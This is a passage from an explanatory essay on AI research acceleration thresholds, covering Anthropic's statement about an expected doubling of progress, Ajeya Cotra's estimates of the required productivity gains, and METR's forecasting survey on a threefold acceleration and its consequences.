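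A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The words "or expect" make this possible. They are useful because benchmark scores are available only after a company has designed, trained and tested a model, so the research behind them may be months old. If Anthropic had to observe a doubling over a full year, it would begin its precautions only after a year of doubled progress. Acting on an expected doubling lets it start earlier, as the decision rule recommends.

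The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. The declaration is fairly credible, since a company about to sell shares has reasons to avoid announcing that it has crossed a safety threshold. But the announcement could also impress investors who want fast progress, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem.

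Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report put human-level AI in the 2050s, now works at METR. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her argument also shows how much a doubling would require. In Anthropic's example, a doubling means 81-fold progress. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to provide a 27-fold gain instead of a threefold one. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers' labour has to become nine times (3²) as productive.

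Cotra gives a range of four to nine, and raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 that staff reported but far above the 3.5 that Kwa's formula requires. Cotra's figure is higher than Kwa's mainly because she applies the formula only to algorithms, while Kwa applies it to progress as a whole. She also warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require AI help to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it will.

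Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of such scenarios who thought METR's report was "missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Requiring that evidence would be a sensible early step for a government, because it costs little and informs every later step. Access now depends mostly on the companies. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company is also considering policy changes that would preserve human control over the development of new models.

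### Defining a threefold acceleration

People can interpret even a carefully written threshold differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, defined as "effective compute" growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

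Effective compute combines the amount of compute a model uses with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new model used twice as much compute as an old one and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute would increase fourfold. To estimate the increase, forecasters had to imagine a team that had the old algorithms and about three months to adapt them to more compute. The increase is how many times the old model's compute that team would need to match the new model. An imaginary panel of experts would decide when two models were equally good, based on their economic value.

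Besides using a different number from Anthropic's, this definition counts acceleration from any cause, including a surge in spending on chips, and requires the faster pace to last two years. Starting from the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute would have to grow about 530,000-fold in those two years to meet the definition.

The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts barely changed their median, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. The superforecasters' change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for that result. Success on a set of day-long research tasks would be weak evidence for both groups, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027. These medians are fragile because there were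 so few participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

Although the definition was detailed, the participants' explanations suggested that some had read it differently. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split.

They disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss from one of these events. The expected loss is $180 million at a probability of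 18%, which easily justifies the precaution, but only $5 million at 0.5%, which is half what the precaution costs. Two people can therefore agree that AI progress has probably tripled in speed and still disagree about whether to take the precaution.
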